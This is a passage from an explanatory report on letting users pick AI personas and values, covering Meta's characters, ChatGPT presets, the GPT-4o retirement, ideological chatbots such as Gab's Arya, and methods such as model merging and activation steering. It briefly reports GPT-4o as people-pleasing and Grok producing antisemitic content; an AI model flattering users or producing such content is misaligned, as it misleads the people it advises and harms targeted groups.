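Sternlicht's examples are trivial, but the same mismatch could matter more for values. A user who picked a character because they admire the celebrity's views on honesty or religion would instead get whatever views Meta's training and instructions produced, presented with a face they already trust.

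Meta disclosed little about how it built the characters. The characters used its Llama 2 technology. Meta (2023) described training its models to fit company safety guidelines, asking insiders and outside experts to look for faults, and adding guardrails against inappropriate conversations. Meta didn't say in the launch announcement whether it had trained each character separately or given one model 28 sets of instructions.

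At the launch, Zuckerberg said of Meta's characters that "this is about entertainment" (Oreskovic, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just launched Meta’s plan to catch up on AI*). The demonstration was a role-playing game with the character that had Snoop Dogg's face. Meta never presented the suite as a way to match people with characters that shared their values.

### Why did Meta drop the celebrities?

Meta withdrew the celebrity versions in summer 2024, less than a year after announcing them. TechRadar's *Meta’s celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows* relays a report by the technology publication The Information that the characters' Facebook and Instagram pages had disappeared. The Information also reported that the characters had attracted few followers, especially compared with the celebrities' own accounts, and that Meta had paid some of the celebrities millions of dollars. A Meta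 spokesperson said the company had learned a great deal from building the characters, which doesn't explain why it withdrew them.

Some commentators took the closure as a sign that the whole idea was flawed. A columnist at Social Media Today, who had called the characters a gimmick at launch, wrote that nobody wants to talk to a bot version of a celebrity and that people use social media to connect with other people. The columnist may be right about celebrity bots, but offered no data on how many people used the characters or why they stopped.

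The closure is poor evidence that people reject choice. Follower counts measure how many people want to see a character's posts, not how many want its advice. Meta was also testing several things at once: celebrity faces, fictional personalities, chatbots inside social apps and a choice among them. Any of these could have put people off. Licensing famous faces is also expensive, so Meta may have had good reason to stop even if people liked having a choice.

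TechRadar reports that people could still talk to some of the chatbots on certain Meta platforms, but without the celebrities' faces. Bru, which had used Tom Brady's face, now had an AI-generated picture of a man in a football jersey. If Meta had published Bru's usage before and after the change, the figures would have helped to separate the character's appeal from Brady's.

### From picking a character to writing one

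In the same week, Meta opened AI Studio to the US public. Users can create and share characters, which are written personas with a name, some traits and instructions. Creators can also build versions of themselves to answer fans' questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as running on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web, with millions of users.

Character.AI had already built a large catalogue of user-made characters. Nie and colleagues cite the millions of users of Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and Replika as evidence of significant demand. This popularity strongly suggests that people want to choose among chatbots with different personalities. But these services attract people who want entertainment or company, and those people may choose differently when they need help with a tax return or a moral decision. Large catalogues of companions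 also bring risks, particularly for minors.

With AI Studio, Meta largely no longer has to guess which characters people want. When it offered 28 characters, someone at Meta had to decide to include a golfer but not, say, a patient grandmother. Now a user who wants the grandmother can write her, and others can use her too. However, users have to put their preferences into words or search through characters that strangers have described.

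This works only if the model follows the character's description. Meta first built its model from Llama 3.1. Nie and colleagues report that over successive versions, the rate at which it followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and the rate at which it violated them fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. To collect training data, Meta had annotators chat with characters, challenge them mildly, mark any answer that broke the character's description, and write a better one if both available answers failed. The figures are Meta's own, and they cover characters for social chat, so they may not carry over to advice on moral questions.

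Part of Meta's method is relevant to any menu of personas. Its reward model receives the character's instructions along with the conversation, so it can score a sarcastic answer high for a character like Zach and low for one like Sally. Meta also limits each character to 3% of the conversations it selects for training. Without this limit, the most popular characters could dominate the training and make the others more like them.

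A user could also write values into a character, which the 2023 suite didn't allow. The user with the dishonest colleague, for example, could instruct a character to put honesty before loyalty and then ask it for advice. This comes closer to the proposal than either product that Lambert and colleagues named. The user would still have to notice whether the advice was based on honesty or only mentioned it.

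All the characters share one underlying model, however, and Meta trains that model for engagement. Annotators rank answers by how engaging they are, and Meta selects some training examples using a prediction of whether the user will reply within ten minutes. In week-long trials with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in what Meta calls breadth and 19.4% in what it calls depth.

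These trials show that the characters all share the goal Meta used in training the model. A user can make a character blunt or gentle but can't change that goal. If a user writes a character to keep conversations short, for example, the training partly works against it. The trials compared one version of the model with another, so they don't show whether people benefit from having a choice of characters.

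## What can users of today's assistants choose?

In February 2023 OpenAI promised an upgrade that would let each user define ChatGPT's values. As of late 2026, ChatGPT has a page of personalisation settings, but nearly all of them concern style. Users can pick a tone, adjust its warmth, cut down on emojis and set how long the model reasons before answering. People who want an assistant that puts honesty before loyalty still have to write that instruction themselves, or use one of the small services that sell a chatbot with a religious or political outlook.

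### ChatGPT's presets and controls

OpenAI launched its first four presets on 7 August 2025, the same day as its model GPT-5. In November, with GPT-5.1, it renamed all four and added three more, which made eight options including the default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record these changes. By September 2026 its help page no longer offered Nerdy:

| August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI's description, shortened |
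|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | Default | Clear and neutral |
| Cynic | Cynical | Cynical | Sarcastic and dry, but practical |
| Robot | Efficient | Efficient | Concise and plain |
| Listener | Friendly | Friendly | Warm, with light wit |
| Nerd | Nerdy | Withdrawn | Playful and curious |
| – | Professional | Professional | Polished and precise |
| – | Candid | Candid | Direct and encouraging |
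| – | Quirky | Quirky | Playful and imaginative |

In November 2025, Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, gave the company's reasons in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT, and some wanted direct, neutral answers while others wanted empathy and conversation. She conceded that eight personalities can't cover human diversity, but said that many people prefer a few guided choices to a large number of settings.

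Her account of OpenAI's user research also contains an argument against presets. She wrote that most people need both directness and empathy, and want a single assistant that adapts its tone to the conversation. A preset applies to every chat, so someone who picks Efficient for work gets the same clipped manner when they ask whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. OpenAI's sample answer to that question begins, "You are assuming intent from silence."

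OpenAI states that a preset does not change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. A preset also has little effect on specific items a user asks ChatGPT to produce. For example, a user who has chosen Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs gets code without chatty asides.

But the presets seem to change the advice as well as the tone. OpenAI published sample answers to someone who wants a quick tip before a big presentation. The Efficient answer is to pick one core message and repeat it, while the Friendly answer is to take two slow breaths and make eye contact with a friendly face. On the unanswered message, the assistant tells the user that they are probably overthinking it under Friendly, Candid and Professional, but that they can't conclude anything yet under Efficient. These examples are only suggestive, because they are single samples that OpenAI chose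 to illustrate a contrast, and a language model can give different advice when asked twice under the same setting.

Some presets also come close to being choices about values. OpenAI describes Friendly as helping users make their own decisions and Candid as giving honest feedback with clear next steps. The user with the dishonest colleague might get a set of trade-offs from Friendly and a recommendation from Candid. How far an adviser should steer people is partly a moral question, even if it appears in the menu as a choice of tone.

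In December 2025 OpenAI added four finer controls, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can turn each one up or down or leave it alone. With seven base styles, that makes 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, although many of them must be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how each control changes an answer about preparing for a job interview, and the samples for less warmth and less enthusiasm are almost the same. Both recommend researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples and planning the logistics, in the same flat register. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* reports, after a weekend of testing, that the controls took effect at once and made ChatGPT sound like anything from a human resources department to an overdramatic friend.

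### When settings conflict

A preset is one of several sources of instructions. Users can also write custom instructions, which are standing requests in their own words. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the length limit for these on most paid plans from 1,500 characters to 5,000, or roughly 800 words. ChatGPT's memory adds details from earlier conversations.

These sources can conflict. According to OpenAI, a saved memory may override a preset or mute it. For example, if someone told ChatGPT a year ago that they like serious, professional answers and now picks Quirky, they may get very few jokes and not know why. An instruction given during a conversation can also hide the preset's effects.

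Memory has become more automatic, which makes such conflicts harder to foresee. Since June 2026, OpenAI has been moving users to a system that updates memories without the user requesting it. Users can read a summary of their memories, correct it by typing a change, or delete it. This resembles the editable profile that Gârbacea proposed. Users can also see how much their profile changes an answer by asking the same question in a temporary chat, which by default ignores memory and custom instructions.

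Custom instructions are the only place in ChatGPT's settings where users can state values directly. Simo admitted that ChatGPT had not always followed them. Some users told it to avoid em dashes and got them anyway, or defined a personality that drifted as the conversation went on. She said that GPT-5.1 would follow such instructions more reliably over several turns. But a user who asks for honesty before loyalty will find lapses in the advice much harder to notice than a stray em dash.

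### How many people change the default?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. OpenAI gave the figure while explaining why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit it traced to Nerdy. If all seven alternatives to Default had been as popular as Nerdy, they would have produced 17.5% of responses, and Default would have produced the rest. This is a rough estimate at best, because Nerdy may have been less popular than the others and because counting responses gives heavy users extra weight. Still, 2.5% of 800 million users would be 20 million people.

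The same 2.5% of responses contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Nerdy's system prompt called for playful language, and OpenAI had also rewarded the nerdy style during reinforcement learning. That reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. As training went on, goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Training one variant can change others that share the same model, and in this case people who had never opened the settings got some of Nerdy's habits.

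OpenAI withdrew Nerdy on 17 March 2026 and moved its users to the default. At the time, it said it wanted to simplify the options and improve response quality. It published the goblin story six weeks later.

Users paid far more attention to a different setting. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature let it use their connected health data without asking permission each time. It then made this the usual default for new users of the feature. Many people may put up with a slightly wrong tone that they would change if asked, because it doesn't interrupt them and require a response, as a permission request does.

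### The protest over GPT-4o

Some users care a great deal which model they get. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the new model the default for all logged-in users and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for GPT-4o back. By 12 August, all paid users had GPT-4o in their model picker by default. Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer after users complained that it was too reserved.

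On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, six months after restoring the model. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure understates demand. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paid subscribers could use the model selector. If one user in twenty paid, for example, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI didn't specify whom it had counted, but 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people, far more than used GPT4All in 2023.

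Paying users had told OpenAI that they needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had become attached to the model, and describes its style as complacent and people-pleasing. OpenAI responded by offering the Friendly preset and the warmth control on its newer models. Some users still tried to recreate GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4o through its API, the service that lets developers build on its models.

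The protest is good evidence that people can tell models apart and that a preset on a new model is a poor substitute for an old model they know. It is much weaker evidence that people want to choose a model's values. The reasons OpenAI reported were about manner and habit, and a user could miss the way GPT-4o talked without disagreeing with GPT-5 about honesty or loyalty. The protesters also wanted to keep a model they already used, so we can't infer from their anger how many people would have picked GPT-4o from a list of unfamiliar models.

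How readily an assistant agrees with its user is a matter of style if it only affects compliments, but a matter of values if it affects whether the assistant tells the user that a plan is bad. Some of GPT-4o's admirers may have wanted the same agreeableness that OpenAI had warned about in 2023. Simo raised this worry when she said that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, which would be a mistake. One reader who thought of ChatGPT as something like a friend replied by asking OpenAI to leave such decisions to adults. Another wanted consistency from tools and pushback from humans, and found that a model's pushback could become paternalistic.

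### What a provider can take away

OpenAI now routinely retires ChatGPT models, as it did GPT-4o. It retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, four months after launching it, and GPT-5.2 on 12 June, after six months. OpenAI says it will generally keep a model available for 90 days after its successor appears. When a user returns to a conversation begun with a retired model, a newer model answers.

OpenAI also plans to retire custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and often share with others. It intends to let owners move them to plugins, a newer format that combines instructions with connections to other apps. Owners will have to test whether the converted versions still behave as they want. By contrast, a GPT4All user who downloaded a model in 2023 can keep running it as long as their computer works.

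An option can also change while its name stays the same. ChatGPT lets paying users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced the amount of reasoning users got from the setting called Extended. It restored the earlier level on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

The model picker gives users fewer ways to choose a model for its character than it used to. In August 2025 a paying user could switch on a list of additional models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, which behaved differently from one another. Since June 2026 the picker has offered Instant, Medium, High and, on the most expensive plans, Extra High and two Pro levels. These options set speed and reasoning effort, while the subscription largely determines the model. From October 2026, Plus subscribers get GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chat, and free users get GPT-6 Luna. The new options are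 easier to understand than a list of model names, and they are probably better for most people who want a harder question answered well.

### Do other assistants offer more?

Other large developers have added similar controls. In November 2024, Anthropic gave Claude preset styles named Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and let users create others from writing samples. Google introduced Gems the same year, versions of Gemini that follow a user's written instructions. xAI added animated companions to Grok in July 2025, and Meta offers characters in AI Studio. Like ChatGPT's presets, these features mainly let people choose the assistant's manner or task, and anyone who wants it to have particular values has to describe them in written instructions.

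Users may get a bigger difference in outlook by switching to another company's assistant. In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, with personalisation turned off and answers limited to 30 words. According to the summary in AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, GPT-5.5, then ChatGPT's main model, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. More than 90% of answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included arguments from both sides, which is close to what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism.

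In the reprint by Jewish World Review, OpenAI says it could not replicate the test's findings, and Anthropic objects that the method doesn't reflect how most people use its products, since Claude normally has more room for context. The complaint about the 30-word limit is fair, but the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini usually fitted both sides within it. If the result holds up, a person who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini for an unrelated reason, such as price, also changes how their assistant handles contested questions, though neither company lists that as an option.

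### Chatbots sold by their outlook

A few services advertise their values. Proto Thema's *New conservative AI chatbot drops named after President Reagan* (May 2023) described a chatbot in the TUSK web browser that would promote conservative values, and contrasted it with ChatGPT, which had written a glowing poem about President Biden. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* names two later alternatives from conservative social media companies, Gab AI and Truth Search.

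Gab gave its chatbot an outlook at least partly through a system prompt. Users who obtained an early version of the prompt found that it included the line "You are against vaccines". A prompt like this bundles opinions. A voter who wants lower taxes and has had every recommended vaccine might reasonably pick a right-wing chatbot, and would then get medical views that weren't on its label.

Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, claims that Arya is the only model that reliably scores on the right in the political compass, a quiz that places people on two axes. He made the claim in a promotional email, so it is weak evidence. Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, reports that he was celebrating an episode in which Grok had produced antisemitic content. Prospective users can't tell from a chatbot's position on two axes whether it will produce such content.

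Magisterium AI, which the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders launched in 2023, takes its outlook from a collection of religious and philosophical texts. It is named after the Catholic Church's teaching authority. In 2024, it drew on more than 5,700 official church documents and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, according to *Catholic chat bot*, published by the US bishops' conference (USCCB). The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful* (2025) put the total at 27,000 documents, and by mid-2026 ThePrint reported more than 32,000.

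A library is easier to inspect than a prompt, if users can see what is in it. The library also determines whose values the chatbot represents. Magisterium AI explains what the Church teaches, so a Catholic who disagrees with the Church on a subject such as contraception, as many do, would get an accurate account of Church teaching that conflicts with their own view.

Sanders's company, Longbeard, discloses less about how the system turns these texts into answers. The theologian Ang (2025) needed the company's confidential materials to write his detailed assessment of Magisterium AI. He proposes improvements and devotes a section to expanding the database. The National Catholic Reporter found that the service does not always work as advertised. Experts in church teaching could provide better evidence by comparing answers from Magisterium AI and a general assistant to the same questions, without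 knowing which system wrote which answer.

Religious users have some reason to look beyond the general assistants. Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* describes a study by researchers connected with four religious universities, which found that AI models consistently left religious perspectives out of their answers. The models also subtly encouraged conversion to some faiths and discouraged conversion to others. Even so, Longbeard claimed only up to 100,000 monthly users for Magisterium AI in 2025, or about one for every 8,000 people using ChatGPT.

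Longbeard plans to launch a successor, Ephrem AI, in 2027. It will answer moral and spiritual questions and offer prayers and readings. The National Catholic Reporter describes its underlying model as specialised. Sanders argues that whoever shapes AI will shape "the anthropology of the next generation", and he wants the Church to take that role. Lambert and colleagues imagined users choosing a model that matched their existing preferences, whereas Sanders is offering one meant to shape them.

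## How are models with different preferences made?

OpenAI made its Nerdy preset by combining a written instruction with training that rewarded a nerdy style. Researchers have also trained a separate model for each profile, merged models with different strengths, trained one model to take the profile as input, combined several models as they generate text, and adjusted finished models with prompts or changes to their internal state. These methods differ in the resources they require and in how finely a user can adjust the result.

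One example can run through all of them. Suppose a user mostly wants short answers but also some warnings, so her profile gives brevity a weight of 0.7 and caution a weight of 0.3. She asks whether she can fast for three days. One reward model scores the possible answers for brevity and another scores them for caution, both from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Brevity | Caution | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
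| A one-line yes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Two sentences, one on who should not fast | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| A page of risks | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

The two-sentence answer suits her best, though only by a small margin.

### One training run per profile

The most direct method is ordinary RLHF with a weighted sum of rewards in place of the single reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

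The developer needs a starting model, a reward model for each quality and the weights. If the starting model is equally likely to give any of the three answers and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the two-sentence answer 59% of the time, the one-line yes 40% and the page of risks 1%.

The user can't adjust the model after training, so if she later wants brevity and caution to count equally, the developer has to train another one. Offering every profile in steps of 0.1 would take 11 training runs for two qualities, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) calls this prohibitively expensive for language models. Researchers now train a separate model for each profile mainly as a baseline for judging cheaper methods.

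The weights also mean little unless the reward models use the same scale. If caution scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the page of risks would score 3.07 and the two-sentence answer 2.36. A user who asked mostly for brevity would then get the longest answer.

Even on a common scale, a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose the one-line yes scores 1 for brevity and 0 for caution, the page of risks scores 0 and 1, and the two-sentence answer scores 0.4 on both. The two-sentence answer is on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one quality without doing worse on another. But if the weights add up to 1, the two-sentence answer always totals 0.4 and one of the extreme answers always totals at least 0.5, so the two-sentence answer is never chosen. Tossing a coin between the extremes would average 0.5 on both qualities, but the user, who wanted a short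 answer with a warning, would get a bare yes half the time and a page of risks the other half.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a simple game in which a character can fish or gather wood. The researchers trained a separate player for each of nine pairs of weights for the two rewards, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. The players often pursued one reward and neglected the other instead of balancing them as the weights specified.

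### Merging trained models

A developer can avoid most of those runs by training one model for brevity and one for caution, then averaging their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i = 0.7\,\theta_{\text{brief}} + 0.3\,\theta_{\text{caution}}.$$

If a parameter is 0.20 in the brief model and 0.10 in the cautious one, giving the models weights of 70% and 30% makes it 0.17 in the merged model. The user can change the weights at any time without further training, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. The two models must have the same architecture and start training from the same parameters, because otherwise the same parameter may have different functions in each.

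Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, tested merging on three dimensions of preference with two options each. Answers could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or very informative, and be friendly or unfriendly, which makes eight possible profiles. They started from Tulu-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers better fitted each option. They then trained six models, one per option, and merged the three that made up a profile.

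For $n$ two-way dimensions, merging needs $2n$ trained models, whereas training a separate model for every combination needs $2^n$. That means six models instead of eight for three dimensions, and 20 instead of 1,024 for ten.

To compare merging with other methods, the team used 50 prompts and all eight profiles. Judges compared two answers on each of the three preferences, and the answer that won on more of them won the comparison. Ties didn't count. GPT-4 did the judging in one round and 24 crowdworkers in another:

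| Method | Average win rate, GPT-4 judging | Average win rate, people judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merged models | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| One model trained by reinforcement learning on all eight profiles | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| One model trained to imitate answers GPT-4 had picked | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| The original model with the profile in its prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| The original model | 44.0% | 42.4% |

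GPT-4 ranked the merged models first, but people preferred the single model trained on all eight profiles. The human result deserves more weight, because GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for the training data. The team chose which version of each model to keep by its reward on the same 50 prompts, so the trained models may have done somewhat better here than they would on new prompts.

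Merging makes it easy to add options. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of profiles rose from 8 to 16. They trained only two more models for merging but had to retrain the single model on all 16 profiles. GPT-4 then preferred the merged models in 59% of decided comparisons, though people might again have disagreed with it.

The main weakness of merging is that training never tests the merged model. A language model's layers do not respond proportionally to changes in their parameters, so averaging two models' parameters need not average their behaviour. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that even if the separate models are perfectly trained, the best model for a given set of preference weights may not be any average of them. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*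 (2025) reports that if the separate models differ too much, the merged one can do badly on every quality.

*Merge and Guide* (2025) partly remedies this by training each model on a mixture of rewards before merging. For example, a developer could train one model with weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for caution, and another with the weights reversed. To reach 0.7 and 0.3, the developer would merge five sixths of the first model with one sixth of the second. Both models would have learned to trade off brevity against caution, so their average should be closer to the best policy for the profile.

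### One model that reads the profile

A single model can serve many profiles if the developer includes the profile in the training prompts. He and colleagues put the reward weights before each prompt as labelled numbers and vary them during training, which changes the reward accordingly. In the fasting example, the page of risks scores 0.37 with weights of 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for caution. With the weights reversed, the same page scores 0.73 and becomes the best of the three answers. The model thus learns to answer the same question differently depending on the numbers, which the user can change at any time after training.

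The Multi-Objective Control method also treats the weights as targets. It penalises the model when its average scores differ too much from the numbers in the prompt, so a brevity weight of 0.7 partly means "aim for a brevity score of 0.7". This makes the effect of changing a weight more predictable, but it isn't quite what a weight usually means, since a user who cares mostly about brevity may want answers to be as short as possible.

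He and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a single workstation graphics card. They used 11 pairs of weights and tested two trade-offs, humour against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. They measured whether a higher weight on a quality led to more of it, with 1 for a perfect match in order. They also measured hypervolume, which is roughly the area of score combinations that a method's answers equal or beat:

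| Method | Models trained per trade-off | Match with the order of the weights | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 1 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| One run per profile | 5 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Merging | 2 | 0.98 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| One model trained by imitation, with target scores in the prompt | 1 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

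The single model also did well with weights not used in its training. These results are encouraging but less decisive than they look. The separately trained models covered only five profiles, and hypervolume tends to rise with the number of profiles tested. The perfect match in order shows that giving a quality more weight produced more of it, but not how much more. All the scores came from reward models, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments would be stronger evidence.

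Lee and colleagues studied which profiles a developer should train on. Their prompts state the weights as percentages, so the example profile would read "Be 70% brief, 30% cautious." They found that the best mix of training profiles depends on the qualities involved. Training mostly on balanced profiles worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with almost no range. Training on more extreme profiles restored that range.

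A developer can't easily know in advance which mix of profiles to train on, so a method called MAESTRO adjusts the mix during training. After each batch of answers, it shifts the mix towards the profiles on which the model scores worst. On most of the tasks tested, with up to three qualities, MAESTRO gave the best range of trade-offs. Training took 8.95 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the total needed for one run per profile and less than half of what any rival method used. However, the model may score badly on a profile because its qualities are hard to achieve together, in which case extra training on it is partly wasted.

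The profile can also be written in words. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) starts with a rubric, a written description of what earns a high or low score on some quality. A strong language model then writes one answer that would score high and one that would score low, and describes each kind of answer in a system prompt of two or three sentences. In the fasting example, one prompt might ask for very few words and the other for full detail.

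Each pair of answers appears twice in the training data, once with a prompt that asks for few words, where the short answer is labeled preferred and the long one rejected, and once with the other prompt, where the labels are swapped. Gallego then trains a model on these pairs with the method of Rafailov and colleagues, and the model learns to switch its preference according to the prompt.

Gallego trained five open models on 900 such examples, using four rubrics for writing style and three target levels. Another language model judged whether the answers reached the requested level. One model's accuracy rose from 60% to 83%, and the other four improved by 9 to 26 percentage points. That is a large gain from little data, but the tests used the same rubrics as the training. The tests also covered only style, and Gallego leaves combining several qualities for future work, so the method might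 not handle brevity and caution together.

All of these methods put every profile into one set of parameters, so training for one profile can affect the others. Mentions of goblins spread this way from OpenAI's Nerdy profile to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. To add a new quality, a developer also has to retrain the shared model.

### Combining models while they write

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer can train one model for brevity and one for caution, as for merging, but leave their parameters separate and combine these probabilities instead. Shi and colleagues use the rule

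$$\pi(\text{token}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{brief}}(\text{token})^{0.7}\;\pi_{\text{caution}}(\text{token})^{0.3}.$$

The effect is easiest to see with whole answers. With β at 0.1, a model trained only for brevity gives the one-line yes 88% of the time and the two-sentence answer 12%. A model trained only for caution gives the page of risks 98% of the time and the two-sentence answer 2%. Multiplying the weighted probabilities gives the two-sentence answer a 59% chance. That makes it the most likely answer, because each of the others has a probability close to zero under one of the models.

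Raising each model's probability to the power $w_i$ and multiplying the results gives exactly what a separate training run for the profile would produce. In the formula for the optimal policy, each model's probability is the starting probability times $e^{r_i/\beta}$, so the multiplication adds up the weighted rewards in the exponent.

Nobody can list every possible answer to a real question, so Shi and colleagues apply the rule one token at a time and pick the highest-scoring token. This is an approximation, because the best next token doesn't always lead to the best answer. In their tests with three equally weighted qualities, the method earned 12.8% more reward than merging, but it did worse than separately trained models at balancing harmlessness and humour.

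The user can change the weights freely, and the models can differ in size as long as they divide text into the same tokens. But every model has to run for every token. An answer using the example profile therefore takes roughly twice as much computation as one from a single model, and adding a third quality would make it three times as much.

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this burden by leaving the main model unchanged and training one smaller model to guide it. The guide takes the user's weights as an input and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The system raises the guide's probabilities to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplies them by the main model's. In the example, the guide would receive the weights 0.7 and 0.3 and raise the probability of tokens that lead to a short, somewhat cautious answer.

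Lin and colleagues tested helpfulness against harmlessness with 11 pairs of weights, using models with 7 billion parameters and again scoring with reward models. PARM reached a hypervolume of 113, compared with 99 for a separate guide for each quality, 90 for the method of Shi and colleagues and 70 for merging. These numbers aren't comparable with those of He and colleagues because the reward scales differ.

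Lin and colleagues also used a guide with 1.1 billion parameters to steer a model with 7 billion, this time with three qualities. Writing 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM, 48 with three separate guides and 59 with three models combined by a version of the rule from Shi and colleagues. These timings come from one graphics card. A commercial service would be much faster, but the three methods would probably rank in the same order. A guide with 7 billion parameters also worked on a main model with 65 billion, so a developer with little computing power could make variants of a large model.

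Guiding a model requires its full list of next-token probabilities at every step. Developers of closed models seldom share these, so in practice the method is mostly limited to developers themselves and users of open models.

### Prompts and activation steering

Writing a prompt is the easiest way to make a variant. The user could write, "Answer as briefly as you can, and mention only serious risks." She can ask for anything she can put into words, including rules and exceptions to them, such as full detail about medicines.

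However, numbers like 0.7 and 0.3 have no fixed meaning in a prompt unless the developer has trained the model to use them, as Lee and colleagues did. A model's default manner can also be hard to override. To address this, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities under the user's prompt with those under a default prompt, then amplifies the difference. The user can adjust how strongly the prompt applies, but the method requires computing two sets of probabilities for each token.

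Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one quality, such as short and long answers to the same questions. They then find the typical difference between the activations for the two sides. This difference gives a direction, $v$, which they add while the model writes:

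$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda v.$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations and λ sets the strength of the change. For the example profile, a developer could add a brevity direction with strength 0.7λ and a caution direction with strength 0.3λ. The user could then adjust both without retraining. These strengths don't measure how much the user cares about each quality, and setting them too high can make the text less fluent or less relevant.

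*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses steering for values rather than style. It has directions for 31 values, including tradition, truthfulness, fairness and honour. Each direction comes from pairs of texts that describe the same situation and differ only in their stance on the value, so that the topic doesn't affect the direction. For each question, a classifier picks the six most relevant values, and a steered model writes a comment from the standpoint of each. If the user asks for a particular value, the system passes the comment that fits it best to a second model, which writes the final answer. The user with the dishonest colleague could get advice based on truthfulness this way.

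Zheng and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether VISPA gives users the outlook they requested. On a healthcare benchmark, it was the most accurate method or close to it with most of the seven models tested, and it clearly led with three. It had no such lead on a general benchmark, where its answers were correct for the requested attribute 37.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for a method that prompts a model to play different roles. It was clearly better on that benchmark at reproducing a population's spread of opinion, with an error of 0.23 compared with 0.38, but that doesn't help a user who wants to choose an outlook. The final answers on the general benchmark came from a version of Llama 2, which was released in 2023, and newer models might do better with either method.

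*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts and steering more directly, on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets ranged from broad ones, such as sounding enthusiastic, to strategies, such as celebratory emphasis, to literal ones, such as including the word "hooray". A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it met the target, answered the question and read as fluent text.

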